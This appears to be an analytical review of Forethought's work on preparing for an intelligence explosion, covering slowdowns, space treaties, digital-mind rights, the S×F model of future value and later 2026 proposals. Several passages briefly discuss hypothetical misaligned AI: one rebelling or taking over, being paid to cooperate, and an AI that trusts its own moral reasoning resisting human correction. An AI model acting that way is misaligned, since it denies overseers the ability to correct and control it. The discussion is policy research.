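Any international deal also has to bind a winner who no longer needs it. Otherwise, a promised 20% would depend almost entirely on the winner's goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that binding the winner is very hard and hope AI will help, perhaps through the treaty-bound armies described above. Such a system would have to be working before either side pulled decisively ahead, and a badly drafted deal could become permanent. Spreading data centres across democracies wouldn't help China enforce a deal against an American winner.

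### Three ways to slow down

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to slow the fastest part of the intelligence explosion to give people and institutions more time to react. They suggest doing this through a secure lead for one country or coalition, safety regulation, and an earlier start to the explosion.

With a secure lead, the United States and its allies could pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, Avi Parrack argues that the United States probably has enough of a lead to slow down. Its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which will speed up research and provide many more AI workers as research becomes automated. He thinks most of the danger comes from two setbacks happening at once, such as slowing down while export controls fail.

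But a lead big enough to allow a pause may also be big enough for the leader to dominate everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the leader promise the others a share of the power and benefits. The table above suggests that the leader should make this promise early, while it still has something to gain from a deal.

A similar conflict arises within the leading country. A single national project would make a pause easier to order, but whoever ran it would have exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants any plan for it to include safeguards against coups. If the country led with several companies instead, they would have to slow down together, which would probably require a law.

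Regulation could do this partly as a side effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention mandatory tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before release, and even welfare rights for AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. But an intelligence explosion could take place inside a company, with unreleased models doing the research, so the rules would need to cover internal use as well.

Regulation would also need international agreement, or it would favour the countries that ignored it. MacAskill (2026) has since proposed rewarding countries that verifiably pause AI development by letting them send delegates to draft treaties on matters such as AI, newly accessible resources and digital rights. The reward is attractive only if the treaties will bind countries that refuse to pause, which may include the most powerful ones.

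The strangest of the three suggestions is to start earlier, which would use up some of the possible software improvements now. If software can improve a millionfold before it reaches a limit, and automated researchers improve it tenfold every three months, the explosion lasts 18 months. It lasts 12 months if human researchers have already achieved the first hundredfold improvement.

In this example the explosion gets shorter but no slower, and starting sooner helps only if the limit is fairly near. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limit is very distant, far above the human brain. On some measures, language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Starting sooner also leaves less time for the preparation they recommend everywhere else. This suggestion has the weakest case of the three.

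### Rules for space

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose early rules for space and digital minds. They would restrict claims on space resources through bans, a requirement for UN approval, or widely shared norms. The restrictions could be temporary. They could also be "if-then" agreements that apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's.

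The 1% trigger makes agreement easier because countries give up nothing today, but it might leave little time to act. If the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% to match the Earth's in under seven years. If it doubled every three months, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible for automated industry, this would take about 20 months. Inspectors and penalties would need to be ready before the trigger is reached.

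Existing law leaves many questions about space unsettled. The five main UN space treaties date from 1966 to 1979, according to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*. No country may claim outer space, a principle that Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares to the rule for international waters. But fishing boats may keep what they catch in international waters, and a 2015 US law gives American companies similar rights over what they mine in space.

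Later work at Forethought suggests that the danger from space is less extreme. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse ask whether a first mover could shut others out of space by occupying the best orbits and lunar sites or by shooting down their rockets. They estimate an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead from which others can recover, and only about a 5% chance that it gives a decisive advantage. A 5% chance of one country dominating the world still justifies some diplomacy, but on these estimates space is a much smaller concern than coups on Earth.

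Missions to other stars are a separate problem because nobody could call one back. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to require a high degree of international consensus, at least until people have had time to think about settlement with superintelligent help. They expect little opposition, since few space lawyers are thinking about the issue. Enforcement would be harder, because a single unauthorised launch could defeat the rule and a civilisation with large industries in space could easily supply the energy for one. By their calculation, launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output.

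Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, also writing for Forethought, suggest putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe to enforce a narrow code wherever it lands. This would constrain settlers beyond anyone's reach, but it would also lock in the code. Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that identical nightwatchmen could all fail in the same way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected a major new space agreement by around 2027, but this now looks unlikely. For their forecast, they cited *UNISPACE IV* (2024), a note in which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) proposed a conference in Vienna in 2027, the sixtieth anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. UNOOSA suggested that states might draft a declaration there, but it did not propose a new treaty. Its later *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* listed space resources among the possible themes and gave 12 to 23 July 2027 as possible dates.

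Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the UN's space committee could not agree even to hold a conference in 2027, though many members supported one at its June 2026 session. The committee has 110 member states and decides everything by consensus. It also failed to adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda for the following year. Members were arguing over whether documents could use the term "developing countries". Italy, which chairs the committee, was to keep negotiating over the conference and the agenda.

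Nobody is drafting a space treaty that could set a bad precedent for the next sixty years, so advocates have more time than MacAskill and Moorhouse thought. This weakens the claim that space offers an unusually urgent opportunity. But in the meantime, national laws and the first companies to reach space resources will set precedents.

### Rules for digital minds

Nobody knows what would make an AI conscious, and companies have reasons to obscure whether one is. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners benefit from systems that deny having feelings and say they enjoy serving. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear a repeat of factory farming, in which breeders designed chickens for productivity and created them in vast numbers.

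MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for giving digital people some legal rights, such as owning property, making contracts and suing humans who harm them. Other rights would have no human equivalent. For example, an operator can restore a digital person from a saved copy, so the right to leave a situation for good would also have to forbid reloading the copy. Voting is especially difficult, since one vote per copy would give power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

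Giving AIs rights could make an AI takeover less or more likely. An AI that can earn and keep money has an alternative to deception and violence, but it also has more resources if it turns on people. Much depends on how the AI values resources, as in the bargain between rival countries. Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that even a misaligned AI would prefer a probable modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. Developers could then pay such an AI to cooperate, though the offer would give it little reason to do so unless someone guaranteed that it could keep and use the payment.

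MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum design standards for digital minds. A sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reason and say that it wants to leave its situation. Governments might also ban simulations of living people made without their consent. They add that such rules shouldn't depend on agreement about which systems are conscious. This is sensible, but it leaves open which systems a standard for "sentient" minds would cover. It is also hard to check whether an AI is expressing its interests accurately when its developer has trained both those interests and the way it talks about them.

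MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work for now is research into which rights for AI would be desirable and under what conditions. They do not want AI to have as many rights as possible. Some American states have already moved to limit AI's legal status. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment in 2022, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property, marrying or managing a company.

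The Ohio bill also makes owners and developers liable for harm, which addresses a real worry that a company might blame its AI or move assets into the AI's name to escape a lawsuit. But a legislature can make owners liable without deciding that no AI is sentient. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AIs rights to property, contract and compensation would make people safer, because AIs that could gain from trade would have more to lose from conflict. Personhood bans would rule out that approach before anyone knows whether it works. The harm from these bans is probably limited for now, because a later legislature can repeal a state law far more easily than countries can rewrite a treaty.

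## How the proposals developed in Better Futures and later Forethought research

Forethought presented *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* as the high-level agenda for its own work, and several of the paper's proposals have counterparts in later projects. Forethought continued the paper's work on model specifications in its essays on AI character, and the work on space in a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a Forethought list from March 2026, describes eight ventures roughly in order of enthusiasm. The last is a coalition of machine-learning scientists, which revives the paper's proposal for a "union of concerned computer scientists". Forethought was working on two of the eight, AI character and space.

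Some of this work was under way before the paper came out. Lukas Finnveden wrote about AI tools for better reasoning in August 2024. Rose Hadshar's report on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, appeared two days after the paper, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's essay on AI tools followed a day later. The space fellowship and the essays on AI character came roughly a year after the paper, so it is more likely to have prompted them. But the same small group wrote the paper and chose the projects, and might have chosen them without it.

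### Surviving and flourishing

The March 2025 paper is about handling a list of challenges. *Better Futures*, a series of essays that MacAskill published that August, partly written with Moorhouse, is about how good the future will be if people survive. MacAskill expects the future to fall far short of what is possible, even if it is much better than the present.

He splits the value of the future into two parts. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or AI takeover. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Then:

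expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

In his illustration, MacAskill sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which he says is close to his own view, giving an expected value of 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising flourishing to 100% instead would bring it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

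The result is sensitive to both guesses. If the chance of survival is 50%, as Christiano fears, the ratio falls from 36 to 9. If flourishing is also at 50%, the ratio is 1 and flourishing has no advantage in scale over survival.

A lot depends on why *F* should be as low as 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future behaves like a product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds, what they think makes a life go well and how they use resources in space. A society could be free and rich and still lose most of the possible value by getting one of these badly wrong. If the value were a sum instead, a society that got four out of five factors right would keep most of it, and *F* would be much higher.

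In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Phil Trammell argue that preventing a catastrophe may be less valuable than it seems, because the worlds most at risk may also be the ones that would flourish least. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19%, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and flourishing of 1%. Average flourishing is 10%. But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so the future they have saved has an expected flourishing of only 1.9%, which makes preventing catastrophe worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the correlation could run the other way. For example, very efficient AI algorithms might make takeover more likely and also make a good future more valuable.

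They then compare the two kinds of work on three measures:

- **Scale.** They put the problem of poor flourishing at about 100 times the size of the problem of not surviving.
- **Neglectedness.** They think work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people don't want to die, and MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. Few people care as much about what happens to distant star systems.
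- **Tractability.** They think flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on AI rights or space need governments to agree.

Multiplying these estimates makes work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more valuable than work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", so they don't seem to take the result literally. They are least sure how tractable the work is. New fields take years to produce results, so they think this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Their main reason for hope is that preventing AI takeover also seemed close to hopeless a decade ago, until people built organisations and found problems they could work on.

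In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which makes reducing existential risk the overwhelming priority for the long-term future. They argue that the principle makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures lie in between, people can also do a great deal of good by influencing which values and institutions become locked in.

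### Keeping options open and steering

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last main essay in the series, discusses what people could do. MacAskill warns that many of his suggestions may prove "misguided or even net-negative upon further investigation". He offers them to show that there is plenty to work on.

MacAskill divides the proposals into two groups. Some, such as a ban on claiming asteroids, keep options open by delaying events that would force civilisation onto one path. Others, such as a fair rule for dividing asteroids, steer civilisation towards a better path in case it does get forced onto one. He thinks the world probably won't agree to wait before claiming resources in space, so the second kind of work is needed too.

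Much of the first group repeats the March paper, but MacAskill's list of ways to slow the intelligence explosion no longer includes starting it earlier. He adds a single multilateral project to build AGI, and limits on things rivals can see, such as how many power stations or chips each country builds in a year. The United States could keep to such a limit for a year and see whether China did the same. He thinks both governments would want to slow an economy that doubled every six months, because people already in power have a lot to lose from upheaval. These limits would do much less to slow software improvements, which are harder to see.

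The essay also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless governments renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests a fixed term such as 20 years, or one that ends after AI has done a certain amount of computation. The second option would matter in an intelligence explosion, because if technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a 20-year law would span two centuries' worth of change. He especially favours temporary rules for AI rights, space resources and any national or international AGI project, because nobody yet knows enough to settle these permanently.

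His precedent is Intelsat, which its members founded under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But a right to renegotiate is worth much less if one member has become all-powerful in the meantime. Expiry can remove good rules as well as bad ones. If a ban on claiming asteroids lapses, the country with the most rockets benefits, so it has a strong reason to block renewal.

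MacAskill puts more weight on value-alignment, which means giving AI good values of its own. Other safety work aims at corrigibility, where an AI accepts correction, or at control, where it couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Good values would also help if people stay in charge, because they will rely on AI advice, and an adviser of good character could improve their decisions. If AI takes over anyway, one that cares somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth.

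MacAskill would rather give AI a good way of working out what is right than a fixed set of values, because an AI with a slightly wrong method may correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. He acknowledges a trade-off, since an AI that trusts its own moral reasoning also has a reason to resist correction by people. He also doubts that companies will build such AI, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy.

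He also suggests an independent agency to rate how well AI models help their users reason. It would test whether a model is accurate, argues well, can detect when it is making things up and avoids statements that are true but misleading. The ratings could partly offset the preference for flattering models that Cheng found. People who enjoy flattery may ignore them, but a government choosing a model for its officials could require a good score. By 2026, the first project on Forethought's list was a related one, an organisation to test AI character and check models against their developers' specifications.

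### Who should make the decisions

The March paper proposed that responsible people be in charge during the explosion. The product model gives another argument for this, which leads to a conclusion MacAskill is wary of drawing.

Suppose the value of the future is the product of two factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 0. If different people settle them independently, both factors are 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected value is 0.25. If one person settles both and gets either both right or both wrong, the expected value is 0.5, even though neither factor is more likely to be 1 than before. MacAskill gives a version with five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is 1/32 if the factors are independent and 1/6 if they are perfectly correlated.

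A single decision-maker could therefore be better than many, even if somewhat worse at each decision. In the two-factor example, a single decision-maker with only a 40% chance of getting everything right still does better than 0.25. MacAskill notes that this contradicts his case for spreading power. He finds the argument intriguing but, given the "terrible track record" of centralised power, wants more investigation before anyone acts on it.

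The argument also requires less concentration of power than it seems to. Expected value rises when good decisions on different issues tend to occur together, and many separate decision-makers could achieve some of that by sharing good advice and good ways of debating. A single ruler wouldn't guarantee it either, since someone who decides wisely about digital minds may still decide badly about space.

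MacAskill warns people who conclude that they are the responsible ones that power may change what they want or surround them with yes-men. They may also have misjudged their motives from the start, because evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believe they would use power well and then use it for themselves. He also warns that trying to win a bigger share of the future for one's own values means taking it from others, who will resist. He prefers to empower other people, make arguments in public and build institutions that share power. But he doesn't rule out seeking influence, as abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes did for decades.

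### The proposals of 2026

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society aim for a viatopia, an intermediate state from which it is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A good education similarly prepares a teenager who hasn't chosen a career. His provisional list of a viatopia's features includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of possible futures, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

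MacAskill rejects designing a utopia because past utopias tend to horrify later generations. He also rejects only solving the most urgent problems one by one, because that gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His own list includes both abundance and safety, so it doesn't settle the question either. He left a more concrete account for later essays.

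*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), also from Forethought, develops the Intelsat precedent into a plan for building AGI. The United States would lead the project and run it day to day. Its partners would have real influence over a few important decisions, and countries outside the project would share the benefits. Forethought thinks this is more feasible than an equal partnership and safer than a project run by the United States alone. One paper in the series argues that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government. It therefore recommends a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary rules and credible promises to respect other countries' sovereignty.

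Limiting the partners' influence makes it easier for Washington to agree, but leaves them less protected if Washington later ignores them. The series looks for the best version of a single project, although *Better Futures* had concluded that plans for such a project look worse once the quality of the future counts as well as survival. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue most of the series' work.

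MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposed an international convention that would meet once AI crossed a set threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when that had happened. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and host treaty talks, which other countries could join as a reward for pausing too. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far ahead, but late enough that politicians take an intelligence explosion seriously and AI can help draft the treaty.

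A month is very little time for the convention, given that the UN's space committee couldn't even agree to hold a conference. MacAskill expects delegates to do much of the work beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, and says the convention could be extended. The plan also requires the United States to have a lead of more than a month and the explosion to unfold over months or a few years. If it took only weeks, the delegates might meet too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could probably handle it. Critics have pointed out that the panel might announce an explosion that wasn't happening, or that people waiting for its signal might neglect dangers that build up gradually.

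Donors could also fund research done by AI during the intelligence explosion. MacAskill is thinking of macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about how civilisation should handle its future. He argues that donors who fund human researchers today should be willing to fund AI researchers once these are cheaper and better. Forethought has suggested preparing to spend far more than $100 million on computing for this research and arranging early access to new models. It thinks that such preparation, including collecting examples of good reasoning to train models on, could bring useful AI macrostrategy forward by three to six months.

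Forethought expects AI to stay weaker at philosophy and strategy than at skills that are easier to train, partly because these fields have few checkable answers. For the same reason, a donor who spent $100 million on research in these fields would find it hard to tell whether it had produced insight or just persuasive essays. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. Delegating could help donors who can't judge such research themselves, but they would still have to judge whom to trust.

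### Criticism and replies

Some readers doubt that anyone can predict which actions now will improve the world after AGI, because nobody knows what that world will look like. One critic accepted MacAskill's case that events this century could have permanent effects, but saw little evidence that people could tell good effects from bad ones. Immortality, for example, might entrench the people in power or give them time to learn from their mistakes.

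In answers to readers' questions in April 2026, Moorhouse said he wasn't confident that the effects of present actions could last for millions of years, but thought it plausible enough to influence priorities. He added that most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes, so the case for working on them rarely depends on the distant future. This is a good defence of work on coups and AI advice, but a weaker defence of work on other star systems.

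He also agreed that people shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold, a considerable concession given the high hopes for early agreements in the 2025 paper. His case for studying space now rests more on orbital data centres, satellites' role in security, and policies that don't need a treaty. Forethought's recent work has moved in the same direction. In November 2026, its newsletter *ForeWord* discussed whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country might use this to lock rivals out of space.

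Other readers objected that the series says little about futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. The factors in the product model range from 0 to 1, so the model can't represent such a future. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left these futures out to keep the argument focused, and didn't consider them unimportant or very unlikely. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. At the upper figure, a future with ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering would have no net value. He still suspects that making good futures better deserves priority, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of suffering and thinks the worst futures are hard to prevent.

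Leaving them out also makes the argument for a single decision-maker look stronger than it is. In the two-factor example, if getting both factors wrong is as bad as getting both right is good, it counts as −1 instead of 0, and independent decisions have an expected value of 0. A single ruler with even odds of getting everything right also has an expected value of 0, so concentrating power no longer has an advantage. With a 40% chance, the ruler's expected value falls to −0.2.

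Another reader asked why people should aim for a narrow target they will probably miss, when they could steadily improve the future they are likely to get. Moorhouse said that aiming for a great future is a rule of thumb for choosing between actions, and that nobody should simply do whatever makes one most likely. He also warned against treating a future that scores low on MacAskill's scale as worthless, since one with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be far better than the world today.

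He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving the likely one will recommend much the same actions, such as preventing the concentration of power. Under the product model, the two aims could diverge. If only near-best futures have much value, handing every decision to one promising leader can look like a good bet, but someone who wanted steady improvement would refuse it.
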